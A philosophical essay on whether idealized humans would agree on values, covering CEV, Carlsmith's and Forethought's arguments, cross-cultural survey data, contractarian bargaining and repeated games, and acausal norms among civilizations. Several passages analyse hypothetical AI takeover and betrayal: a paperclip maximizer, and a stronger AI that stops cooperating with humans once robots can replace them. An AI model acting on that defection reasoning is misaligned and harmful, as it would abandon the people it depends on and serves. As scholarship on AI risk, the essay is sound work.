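CEV gives fairly definite answers to Lewis's questions. "We" are the people alive when the AI starts, and the ideal conditions are that we know more and are more like the people we wish we were. But Yudkowsky proposes CEV as something to build, not as a definition of goodness. He writes that a CEV would have no moral authority, and that he would have no duty to change his mind if its conclusions differed from his. Treating CEV as a design helps with Egan's problem, because a theory of value must specify what is valuable when people's responses differ, while a machine can wait for them to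 decide or switch itself off.

### A target and a mechanism

Suppose all idealized humans would agree on a complete morality. AI designers would then have a target that every person would accept on reflection, but they would still need a way to make an AI want what idealized humans would want. Universal convergence would have solved this problem, because intelligence itself would lead every superintelligence to that morality. Human convergence comes from features of human minds, so it would not influence a machine that lacks them. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips might predict the outcome of our reflection better than we could, but that would give it no reason to adopt our conclusions.

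Explaining the target to the machine wouldn't be enough either. Yudkowsky criticises people who want to give an AI a short list of moral principles, like the Ten Commandments. A human student understands "do not kill" through emotions she already has, so she knows without being told that it doesn't permit locking everyone in padded rooms for their own safety. Yudkowsky estimates that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so even if ten commandments somehow conveyed ten of them, the machine would disregard all the others. He thinks real attempts would go wrong much sooner. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

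Yudkowsky considers choosing a good goal easier than the hardest part of the work, which is designing the AI's goal system well. A badly designed system could wipe us out whatever goal we had in mind. Agreement among humans would mostly help with choosing the goal, and it would also reduce the temptation to fight over it. Yudkowsky imagines careful al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. They can't expect him to follow the Qur'an, so they would tell him to include the whole world in his extrapolation, hoping that everyone would eventually see the light of Islam. Both sides can then accept the same procedure, since each expects it to vindicate them.

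This works only while each side is confident that its idealized opponents would agree with it. If the programmers became convinced that idealized unbelievers would remain unbelievers, they would have a much stronger motive to extrapolate only Muslims. Doubts about human convergence could therefore make it harder to agree on a target, though they wouldn't change how hard it is to make an AI pursue one.

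AI companies already write down how they want their systems to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its AI, Claude. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, places the document in the tradition of the philosopher John Rawls, who looked for political principles that people with very different worldviews could all accept. Joe Carlsmith, one of the document's two lead authors, has challenged the idea that idealized humans would agree.

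A consensus among human traditions differs from an ethics that binds every rational agent. If such an ethics exists, all human traditions could agree and still be mistaken, and an AI that was right to disagree with them might look to us like one that had gone wrong. If no such ethics exists, the consensus may be the best standard we have, but an AI that rejected it would not be making a mistake in reasoning. In either case, writing down the standard doesn't make an AI care about it. Anthropic relies on training for that, and gives its constitution "a crucial role" in the process.

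### Species and starting points

The group of minds that might agree may extend beyond humans, because some non-humans may care about similar things. Bostrom thinks it would not be very surprising if intelligent aliens cared about food, injury and their offspring, since they too would have evolved. If they lived in groups, they might also be loyal to their friends, resent freeloaders and worry about their reputations. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

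This leaves room for a convergence thesis about evolved social species, a group wider than humanity but much narrower than all minds. The possibility is modest because similar motives can support very different moralities. Aliens who resented freeloaders might count the old and sick among them. Human groups share all the motives on Bostrom's list and have often fought because of them. Still, we could argue with such aliens about fairness, and some of our arguments might work, whereas we could only bargain with a paperclip maximizer.

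Being human may not be enough to make someone's idealized values agree with other people's. Yudkowsky considers what would happen if an AI extrapolated the wishes of a six-month-old baby without regard to anyone else. The baby's genes direct its growth into an adult human, and its parents want that, but nothing in its own mind aims at it. Its extrapolated volition might lead to a sort of super-infant with none of the moral concerns that adults have. Yudkowsky thinks other people's wishes should count here, so that the baby gets to grow up. Someone who thinks each individual's volition should govern only that individual would have to let the baby become whatever its own volition led to.

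An artificial mind could also belong to the group that would agree. An accurate copy of a human brain running on a computer might start with everything that makes moral argument work on people. Membership depends on the motives and ways of thinking a mind starts with and on how it develops from there. Current AI systems are hard to place because they did not evolve and are not copies of anyone's brain, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Whether they picked up human values along with human language depends on how training works, and can't be determined from the evolutionary argument or the map of possible minds.

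## The view that even idealized humans would disagree

People who expect humans to agree with one another, but not with machines, base both expectations on where minds start. But humans don't all start in exactly the same place. If a small initial difference can lead a machine to values we would hate, anyone who holds this view has to explain why a small initial difference between two people couldn't lead one of them to values the other would hate.

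### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), puts this problem to Yudkowsky, who thinks that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky imagines a future designed by a mind that has all our values except our dislike of boredom. It might consist of one wonderful experience repeated forever. More generally, an agent with enormous power can search through so many strange outcomes that the best one by its standard may be worthless by a slightly different standard. Nothing in this reasoning depends on the agent being a machine, so we can restate it about people:

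1. If an agent with enormous power pursues values slightly different from yours, the result will be worth almost nothing to you.
2. This is true whether the agent is a machine or a human being.
3. Even after long reflection, other people's values would differ slightly from yours.
4. So if another person had that much power, the result would be worth almost nothing to you.

Carlsmith has friends who would be content to repeat one experience endlessly, or to live in an experience machine, which gives its user a perfect illusion of a good life. If they still felt this way after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards paperclip maximizers. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, often think in the same style and read the same blogs as negative utilitarians, who care mainly about preventing suffering. But with unlimited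 power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians could also split over which kind of bliss is best, and each faction might consider the others' kind a poor imitation.

The usual explanation of why an AI's values would go astray also seems to apply to humans. Yudkowsky points out that the world corrects false beliefs but not a choice of final goal, and there are many consistent goals to choose from. Nate Soares, of MIRI, expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of conflicting drives, and expects their eventual goals to depend on the details of how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this describes human minds too.

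Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should trust nobody with great power except your present self. Even by next year you might have read a book or fallen in love, and your values might have shifted a little. This is the "deeper atheism" of Carlsmith's title, a lack of faith in anyone else's values. He doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would use such power to make a future far better than one full of paperclips, and that several of the argument's assumptions are questionable. But someone who does accept those assumptions needs an extra claim to avoid the conclusion. The claim that humans would converge on reflection would be enough, but he calls it convenient and, so far, undefended.

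Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the difference between the values that *x* and *y* would have after reflection, and let *t* be the largest difference at which a future designed by one would still be good by the standards of the other. (A single number is a simplification, since some differences matter more than others.) The human-only position requires that *d* is below *t* for nearly every pair of humans, and above *t* for a human and most possible AIs. Arguments that value is fragile are arguments that *t* is small, so they make it easier to believe that an AI would exceed the limit, but also that other humans would. Someone who relies on these arguments therefore can't take it for granted that humans would fall within the limit.

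### Replies to Carlsmith

One reply is that *d* is tiny between humans. We share nearly all our genes, a basic psychology and much of our upbringing, while an AI need not share any of these. Carlsmith grants this but asks how much similarity is enough. The evolutionary argument for a common psychology doesn't settle this, because it allows differences of degree, and the fragility argument sets no lower limit on the differences that matter.

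A defender can add that people differ less than their theories suggest. A man who says that he would fill the universe with identical moments of bliss may be repeating the conclusion of a clever argument. Faced with the real choice, he might feel the same horror as everyone else and revise his theory. This is plausible for some people, and it would mean that the two kinds of utilitarian are closer than they look. But people sometimes revise the feeling instead, as many of Carlsmith's friends presumably did when they came to see nothing wrong with experience machines. We would need to know whether people usually revise the theory or the feeling after much longer reflection.

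Another reply is that humans care about what other humans want. Suppose Alice loves opera and Bob loves football. If Alice only wanted as much opera as possible, a world she controlled would be bad for Bob. But if she also wants Bob to have what he wants, he will get his football, however different their tastes are. She doesn't need to know or share his values, because her own values refer to them, and what she wants for him would change whenever his wishes did.

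This seems to be the best of the replies, because it identifies something that most people have and a paperclip maximizer lacks. But most people's concern for others is strongest for their family and friends and fades quickly beyond them, and Carlsmith notes that much human motivation is selfish or partial in this way. People also tend to respect a wish less when they think it is wrong. Alice may be happy to give Bob football, but not if she becomes convinced that football is cruel or that he would be better off in permanent bliss. Reflection might strengthen her concern for strangers, or it might give her firmer opinions about what is good for them.

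The reply also changes why being human matters in the human-only position. If we are safe with Alice because she cares what we want, and not because her other values closely match ours, then an AI that cared what we want might be safe too. Being human would matter only because humans usually have this motive already, whereas someone would have to give it to an AI.

The last reply is that values aren't so fragile, so *t* is large. Katja Grace, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, compares values to faces. A face without a nose doesn't look human, but systems trained to generate pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. Ruinous errors in values may likewise be easy to imagine but rare in practice. If so, we have less to fear from one another, and also from AIs that have learned roughly what we value. This reply therefore gives more support to someone who trusts both people and well-trained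 machines than to someone who trusts only people.

The human-only position is still consistent, but it requires *t* to fall in the gap between the differences among humans and the differences between humans and AIs. So far its defenders have given reasons to think that this gap exists, but not that *t* falls inside it.

### Walking away from a shared starting point

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that he has been surprised by how many people expect convergence, including some with quite anti-realist views. One likely reason is that people with very different outlooks already seem to agree about a lot, such as the value of health, wealth and freedom. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's essay on convergence that this agreement is weak evidence about where reflection would lead.

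People with different moral theories can agree on a lot today partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists think a life goes well when it is pleasant, while preference theorists think it goes well when the person gets what she wants. Both want to cure malaria, since a sick person has less pleasure and can do less of what she wants. But if we had cured every disease and could redesign human lives however we liked, the hedonist's ideal might be uniform bliss with hardly any wants, and the preference theorist might regard that as barely a life. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share the same stations for much of the journey, then split and can take passengers to opposite sides of the map.

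Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church practised and defended polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. They really do agree with other Americans on this, but the agreement didn't come from argument. Pressure that comes from the need to trade and avoid wars might disappear in a world where groups could manage without one another.

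People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so any agreement among them now is almost no evidence that they would still agree after much more of it. Similarly, if two people start at the same place and walk in straight lines with headings five degrees apart, they will be less than a metre apart after ten metres and almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles.

Forethought depicts reflection as a set of partly random walks from a shared origin. For example, suppose two people begin one step apart, and each takes steps of equal length in random directions. After *n* steps each, their average squared distance is 1 + 2*n*, so after 10,000 steps they will typically be about 141 steps apart (√20,001). An alien that started 1,000 steps away from them and wandered in the same way would typically end about 1,010 steps from either of them. The humans would still be much closer to each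 other than to the alien, as the human-only position says. But if they could live happily under each other's rule only when they were within 50 steps, that closeness would not be enough.

Reflection might not be like this, since people change their minds for reasons, and a good reason may move different people the same way. If both walkers instead went a tenth of the way back towards a campfire before each random step, they would typically end up about three steps apart, however long they walked. It is disputed whether reflection is more like wandering or like returning to a fire, so the comparison doesn't show that people would diverge. It shows only that people's moral views could be close now and later either diverge or stay close.

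New knowledge could also make people's values converge or diverge. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), a blog post, considers what happens when people have to restate their values in new concepts. Values that looked very different might turn out to be about the same thing, and values that were very similar might end up far apart because the result is sensitive to small details. For example, two people may agree that it is wrong to kill. If it becomes possible to copy a person, they will have to decide whether deleting one of two copies is killing. One may realise that she cared about the survival of the person's memories and character, and the other that he cared about each conscious being, a disagreement they could not have noticed before. The post describes a spectrum from divergence, which it calls moral anti-realism, to convergence, which it calls moral realism.

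Technology would also make people's values diverge in new ways. Forethought expects that some people would stay much as they are, some would enhance their bodies, and others would move their minds onto computers and rewrite them. People might also take advice from AIs with different training and personalities. Any convergence that depended on shared human emotions would become less likely as people edited those emotions.

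### If there are moral truths

Forethought argues that we shouldn't expect most people with power to converge on the right morality and act on it, whether or not moral realism is true. It thinks convergence is more likely if realism is true, because the truth could then draw people toward the same view. But if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, they may be far from what we want. Physics turned out to be much stranger than common sense, and ethics might too. We give up very little by accepting strange physics, but accepting a strange morality might require us to give up most of what we care about.

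If externalism is true, people might all come to believe the correct moral view and still not act on it. If internalism is true, they might avoid acquiring the belief because it would motivate them. Forethought compares this to our reluctance to sit through a lecture about charity. A rich man might skip the lecture because he suspects it would change him and he doesn't want to be changed.

This is a good reason to doubt that actual people would follow the moral truth, but a weaker reason to think that idealized humans would disagree, because idealized humans have full information by definition and can't choose to remain ignorant. They would share moral beliefs even if, as externalists allow, they did not share motives. So a realist can still accept that idealized humans would agree about ethics, as long as she doesn't assume that living people would do what their idealized selves recommend.

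It is also far from certain that the moral truth would be alien to us. Many realists treat our firmest moral intuitions as evidence about what is right, much as scientists treat observations as evidence. If those intuitions are reliable at all, the truth can't be completely unlike them. If they aren't, it is hard to see how even very long reflection would find the truth.

### If there are no moral truths

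Without moral truths, agreement would have to come from people themselves. On the simplest subjectivism, a future society would have to adopt your present preferences to be right by your standards. It can't do this for everyone, since preferences already conflict. For example, most people care much more about whether they starve than about whether strangers do. A more sophisticated subjectivist will say that the better outcome is the one you would prefer after some idealized process of reflection. Agreement then depends on whether different people's reflection would lead them to the same preferences.

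They might if there were one correct way to reflect. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that there are objective standards in ethics, and an objective standard for reflection should seem just as doubtful to them. Forethought asks why you should follow a process you don't endorse instead of the one you prefer. If everyone uses their own process, they can differ in many ways without making any mistake:

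- how they resolve conflicts between their preferences, or whether they bother to
- how much weight they give to intuitions about cases, compared with the simplicity of a theory
- which arguments they find persuasive
- how far from their present values they are willing to move.

Forethought calls such open choices "free parameters", and values themselves have them too. Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had. If there are no moral facts, nothing in an experience itself settles how valuable it is. People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle, such as whether beauty or wilderness matters apart from anyone's welfare, and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. Forethought thinks that expecting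 shared human preferences to fix all these choices is like expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

Two people can be likely to agree on each moral question and still be unlikely to agree on all of them. If they face 20 questions and have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, the chance that they agree on everything is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Assuming independence overstates the difficulty, because people who agree about one question are more likely to agree about the next. But ethical theories could involve many more than 20 choices.

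One good reply from an anti-realist who expects humans to agree is that the agreement needn't be exact. If I think your favourite kind of bliss is 95% as good as mine, I lose little when you get your way. The argument from free parameters therefore depends on the same assumption as Carlsmith's argument, that small differences in values lead to large losses.

The other reply is that people who reflect may notice which of their preferences are arbitrary. Suppose a utilitarian learns that she prefers one kind of bliss to another only because she read two books in a particular order. She might stop caring about the difference. If most people reacted like this, reflection would remove the differences that came from accidents and leave people with whatever they had in common. Carlsmith mentions the possibility that human reflection would deliberately avoid conclusions that depend on the path taken,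 and says that this too is a convenient hypothesis in need of evidence. Even if it is true, all our values depend partly on accidents, so someone who gave up every preference that might have gone differently could end up with very few.

Forethought concludes that the human-only position is less plausible than the positions on either side of it. If a morality has to be exactly right to be worth much, human nature is too imprecise to bring people to the same one. Something about the world itself would have to do that, such as much better arguments for the correct view, and it would probably draw in aliens and AIs as well. In the campfire analogy, a fire that everyone can see attracts distant walkers too. If an alien starts 1,000 steps away and, like the humans, goes a tenth of the way back toward the fire before each step, it will join them within about a hundred steps.

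This reasoning is sound if the target is as narrow as Forethought supposes. If the target is broader, shared parts of human nature such as sympathy, love of children and resentment of cheats might keep drawing us back to a range of moral views under which we could all live happily. These feelings would have no effect on a mind that had never felt them. The choice between the human-only position and its rivals therefore depends heavily on how exact moral agreement needs to be.

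### Whether people would follow their idealized selves

Even if idealized humans agreed, living people might ignore their conclusions. Suppose you suspect that after thousands of years of earnest thought, you would no longer see how to justify buying your partner a birthday present instead of giving the money to strangers in greater need. Most people would still buy the present. Forethought suspects that people would often find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealized selves as undesirably alien.

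An AI adviser could help by presenting the arguments one at a time, but an argument that would convince you after a million years of thought with a far better mind may not convince you in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People can also restrict what their advisers may conclude. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. A devout believer might welcome a superintelligent theologian on the condition that it never questioned the scriptures, and an environmentalist might set a similar condition about nature. Both would learn a lot, but their views might end up no closer together.

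It isn't obviously a mistake for a person to prefer her present values to those of a wiser but unrecognisable successor. She isn't getting any fact wrong if there are no moral truths, though if there are, she may be refusing to learn something important. Coherent extrapolated volition gets round this reluctance by having an AI act on people's idealized wishes, but those people might dislike the result.

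### What data on human agreement show

The most encouraging evidence for convergence comes from anthropology. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether seven kinds of cooperative behaviour count as good everywhere: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. They searched ethnographers' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to represent the different regions of the world, and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had marked as relevant.

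The researchers found 962 judgements about the seven behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception was from the Chuuk, a Pacific people, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed that they also respected property. The researchers found no society that regarded any of the seven behaviours as bad, and no significant difference between regions in how often the behaviours appeared as good.

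This is strong evidence against the view that moral codes vary without limit, but it has limitations. On average, a society's records mentioned only 4.4 of the seven behaviours as good, and the lack of any mention of the others doesn't show whether the society approved of them. The third coder's initial agreement with the first two was moderate overall and poor for fairness, although they later resolved their differences. Curry and colleagues note that coders never disagreed about whether a behaviour was good or bad, only about whether a paragraph expressed a judgement at all. The instructions also made positive results easier to get, since the mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval.

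The larger limitation is that people can approve of the same behaviour and want incompatible things. The examples of helping one's group include going to war to defend it, and the examples of helping family include avenging a dead relative. Two peoples who both honour loyalty and courage may honour them in a war against each other. The seven values also conflict within a society. Curry and colleagues found 18 further conflicts of this kind, half of them between family and group. Agreeing that both matter doesn't settle whether a man should report his brother to the police, which a complete morality would have to settle.

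Surveys of present attitudes show disagreement between countries, which is growing on some subjects. The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples in many countries since 1981. It asked 40 questions about values in all seven rounds up to 2022, and the 76 countries that took part at least twice had about 406,000 respondents. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The standard deviation of national averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141% from the first round to the last. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality for children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

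The survey doesn't show a general divergence in human values. Much of the divergence came from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant faster than others, neighbouring countries became more alike, and the gaps on the most divisive questions mostly stopped growing in the last few rounds. Forethought notes that societies tend to become more secular and value self-expression more as they industrialize, which looks like convergence. Countries can move in the same direction at different speeds, so the gap between them can widen for decades even if they eventually arrive at the same place.

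A newer project also found that societies had moved in a common direction but still differed. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, the unwritten rules about how to behave in particular situations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. But rules about appropriate behaviour aren't always moral rules. Someone can think a custom is right for her own country and not object to a different one elsewhere.

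Even perfect agreement among living people would be weak evidence that idealized people would agree. It might come from shared ignorance, social pressure or an economy that rewards the same habits everywhere. Forethought suggests that if China had industrialized first, or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, the values now spreading might have been less individualistic or more authoritarian. Past moral progress also owed a lot to people who protested against their own mistreatment. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't protest, so the process that ended legal slavery may not settle how we should treat them.

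Present disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because it may depend on factual mistakes that reflection would correct. Professional philosophers have reflected more than most people and still disagree about whether there are any moral truths. But they have a career incentive to find fault with one another's arguments, and a few decades of thought is far less than idealized reflection would involve.

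### What would tell us more

Experiments on deliberation can help if they separate the effects of moral reasoning from those of learning the same facts or wanting to get along, which may also bring people closer together when they talk in a group. Researchers would first have to give everyone the same factual information and record which disagreements remained. They could then let people think about the arguments separately, collect their answers in private, and ask again months later, when any wish to please the researchers had faded.

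Varying the order of the arguments would be especially informative. Researchers could take 1,000 people with similar views, randomly give half of them a set of arguments in one order and the other half the same arguments in reverse, and allow plenty of time to reconsider. If the two halves reach the same views, something other than the order is guiding them. If they reach different views and each half is satisfied with its own, then people who began with similar views can diverge without any error that they recognise. The researchers should include questions about unfamiliar cases, such as copied minds or a universe of identical pleasures, because agreement about theft and charity is compatible with every view in this debate.

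To test the human-only position, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with participants whose starting values differ more, first people from very different cultures and then AI systems trained to have different values. If the people converged and the AIs did not, that would support the human-only position. If the AIs converged with them, that would support a wider convergence, although the researchers would have to check that the AIs weren't just repeating what they had learned from human writing or saying what their questioners wanted to hear.

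Idealized reflection might take thousands of years, longer than any experiment on living people can last. Forethought expects that advanced AI would let each person run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods, to see whether they agreed. This would be far better evidence than any survey, but people would first need AI systems they could trust to carry out the reflections honestly.

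## Agreement on rules of cooperation among agents with different goals

People could agree on how to treat one another even if reflection never led them to the same values, and so could machines. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer would each do better if the other kept its promises, stayed out of its factories and helped to punish cheaters. Both might follow these rules as long as doing so served their goals, without coming to care about anything new.

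Agreement on rules of cooperation is compatible with every reading of the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about final goals and the rules are only means. Armstrong accepts that almost any agent would find it useful to be able to cooperate with others "of similar ability". That claim does not cover cooperation between humans and a superintelligence, which would be far more able than we are.

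### Morality as a bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to build a whole morality out of such rules. As a contractarian, he takes moral rules to be the terms that self-interested agents would agree to. Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, quotes his claim that morality is "a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice". Gauthier assumes that the parties take no interest in one another's welfare, so they could include two machines with nothing in common. Gewirth thought that an agent who denies other agents' rights contradicts itself, but Gauthier needs only the claim that agents who won't accept moral rules do worse by their own standards.

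They do worse because each agent's best choice for itself can lead to an outcome that all of them like less. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would rather have two caps than one, and each decides separately whether to hand over their cap. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, so they both keep the caps they like less.

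Gauthier proposes that each agent become a "constrained maximizer", someone who keeps agreements with anyone else disposed to keep them. If agents can tell who has this disposition, those who have it can trade with each other, and nobody will deal with the rest.

Gauthier also has a rule for setting the terms. Suppose Ann earns £100 a day alone and Ben earns £40, and together they could earn £200. Each could gain at most the extra £60. Gauthier compares the fraction of this maximum that each gives up and chooses the terms that make the larger fraction as small as possible. Here each gives up half, so Ann gets £130 and Ben gets £70. He adds that nobody may start from a position gained by making others worse off. If Ann earns £100 only because she took Ben's tools, they have to bargain from what each would have earned without the theft.

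That condition would help us against a machine that had already robbed us, if the machine accepted it. But Gauthier's reason for the condition is that people won't reliably keep an agreement that starts from coercion, so a machine that doesn't need our compliance could ignore the condition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Nicholas Southwood objects that someone who breaks Gauthier's rules has no reason to feel guilty, only to be annoyed at having acted irrationally. This is a serious objection to Gauthier's theory as an account of human morality. But a paperclip maximizer wouldn't mind lacking guilt, and we wouldn't need it to feel any if it reliably kept the rules.

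### When an agreement is worth keeping

Jean Hampton raised the problem that whatever stopped the parties from cooperating before they made an agreement will still be there afterwards, so they will break it. Many critics doubt that choosing a better disposition solves this. A simpler answer is that the parties have a reason to keep the agreement because they expect to meet again.

Suppose that in each round a party gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both fight, 5 if it cheats a party that cooperates, and 0 if it cooperates and the other cheats. In a single round, cheating always pays, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Now suppose that there are many rounds, and that each counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is less than 1. We can think of δ as patience, or as the chance that there will be another round. Both parties cooperate until one cheats, after which they fight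 forever. Each can compare two totals:

- Always cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Cheating now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. In general, δ must be at least (cheating payoff − cooperation payoff)/(cheating payoff − conflict payoff).

The lecture notes *Chapter 10 Infinetely Repeated Games* prove a broader result, called the folk theorem. If both parties are patient enough, they can achieve any average payoffs that the game allows and that both prefer to what they would get by fighting, using strategies that neither can gain by abandoning. The theorem doesn't depend on what the payoffs consist of, so it applies to paperclips and staples as well as to money.

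Cooperation based on repeated interaction requires that the parties never reach a round they know to be the last. Hamilton College's *Game Theory* explains that both parties cheat in a known last round because there is no future to protect. Since nothing they do in the round before can affect the last one, they cheat in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### When one side is much stronger

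The parties in this game are equally strong. If one of them would do better in a fight, its conflict payoff rises, and so does the δ needed to keep it to the agreement. The required δ is 0.67 at a conflict payoff of 2, 0.8 at 2.5, and 1 at 3. Because δ is always below 1, no weight on the future will keep that party to the agreement once its conflict payoff reaches 3. Above 3, it would rather fight forever than cooperate forever, even if it could not cheat.

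The weaker party, by contrast, has more reason to cooperate. If it would get 0 from a fight instead of 1, it has reason to keep the agreement whenever δ is at least 0.4. Its weakness makes it more trustworthy but does not restrain the stronger party.

Cooperation on unequal terms might last where the equal terms considered so far would fail. Suppose that conflict would give the stronger party 3 per round and the weaker party 1. The weaker party could agree to let the other cheat it in every second round. The stronger party would then average 4 and the weaker 1.5, so both would do better than by fighting, and the arrangement would last if δ were about 0.85 or more. This is a stable rule of conduct among agents with different goals, but it is also exploitation. If fighting would give the stronger party 5, the most it can get from any round, no terms would give it a reason to cooperate.

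Armstrong remarks that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating if doing so no longer served its purpose. In the game, this happens when the stronger party's payoff from conflict gets high enough. A machine that needs people to run power stations and mines has a reason to keep its word to them. Once robots can do that work, the machine loses much less by fighting, and it may have expected this for years.

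Contractarians have long faced a version of this problem among humans. They hold that an agent has a place in the bargain only if it can contribute something or threaten to cause trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Lawrence Becker replies that many disabled people can contribute if others accommodate them, and that everyone would gain from an insurance scheme to care for the rest. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis add that people who depend on others can contribute by trusting them, since a society with more trust spends less on enforcing its agreements.

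Both replies help among humans but apply poorly to a superintelligence. Insurance appeals to people who might need it one day, and a machine knows that it won't become a disabled human. The machine would value our trust only while it wanted our cooperation.

Experiments with people also suggest that inequality makes cooperation harder. In *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, participants contributed an average of 9.0 units to a shared account when inequality was weak and 5.1 when it was strong. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) gave 336 people different resources and different abilities to make cooperation productive. Letting people choose their partners, which usually encourages cooperation, could widen the gap between rich and poor. The participants all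 wanted money and the gaps between them were small, so these results are only a hint about what would happen with a far larger gap in power. Still, they make it easy to imagine superintelligences cooperating with one another and excluding humans.

### Norms among distant civilizations

A machine stronger than everyone on Earth may not be the strongest agent anywhere. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) considers civilizations too far apart to exchange signals. Suppose one cares about animals and the other about beautiful paperclips. If each could work out how the other reasons, the first might make some paperclips because it expects the second to give some animals happy lives. This is acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't affect each other.

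Critch thinks that shared norms matter more than bargains between pairs, and that civilizations could reach them by reasoning. It might seem that they would get stuck in an endless loop, with each trying to predict a civilization that is trying to predict it. He points to a result in logic, Payor's Lemma, which avoids this. Let *x* be the statement that both civilizations keep some norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose that their policies together guarantee that they will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. The rest takes six steps:

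1. If *x* is true, then "if *x* is provable, *x* is true" is true as well.
2. So if *x* is provable, the statement □*x* → *x* is also provable.
3. By their policies, if □*x* → *x* is provable, then *x* is true.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, if *x* is provable, then *x* is true. This is □*x* → *x*.
5. We have just proved □*x* → *x*, so it is provable.
6. By their policies again, *x* is true, and both civilizations keep the norm.

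The proof shows that agreement without communication is possible in principle. But it assumes the civilizations already have such policies and can prove things about each other's policies. It doesn't show that a paperclip maximizer would adopt such a policy or include us in it.

Critch expects the common norms to be about respecting boundaries, such as skin, fences and firewalls, and crossing them only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Very different minds can easily recognise boundaries, and most agents need some in order to exist. Under such norms, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. A commenter asked why they would bother, given that humans have so little to offer, a difficulty that also arises in the repeated game.

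Critch strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey these norms, and he doesn't claim that the norms would make AI safe. Another commenter asked whether an AI that didn't follow them would be failing by its own standards. If so, a superintelligence ought to find and follow the norms without our help. Otherwise, the norms give us little protection from it.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more agents whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host might include advanced civilizations elsewhere in a vast universe, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. Its members might all develop similar values, or they might want different things but follow common norms, either because they interact or because each bases its choices on what it expects the others to do. Bostrom thinks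 we have moral and prudential reasons to respect such norms and to build a superintelligence that would respect them. He expects a superintelligence to act on the prudential reasons whatever its goals are, but on the moral reasons only if it has moral motives.

He does not assume that the norms would be fair to the weak. Influence over them might depend on population, or instead on energy or computing power. If it depended on energy or computing power, a superintelligence that followed the norms perfectly might owe us almost nothing.

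### Uncertainty about stronger agents

Still, the possibility of a cosmic host gives a strong machine some reason to treat weaker agents well, because it might turn out to be weak itself. Suppose a paperclip maximizer could gain 5 units by seizing everything we have. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that some stronger agent will punish this by taking 1,000 units from it, its expected loss is 10 units, so it should leave us alone even if it doesn't care about us and isn't sure that anyone is watching.

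But a stronger agent might want something else. If the machine thinks another agent is equally likely to reward it with 1,000 units for expanding as fast as possible, the two possibilities cancel out and it should take the 5. We would need a reason to think that powerful agents are more likely to punish cruelty than to reward conquest. Critch's argument about boundaries offers one, but *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's idea depends on assumptions about the motives of aliens and superintelligences that need better support.

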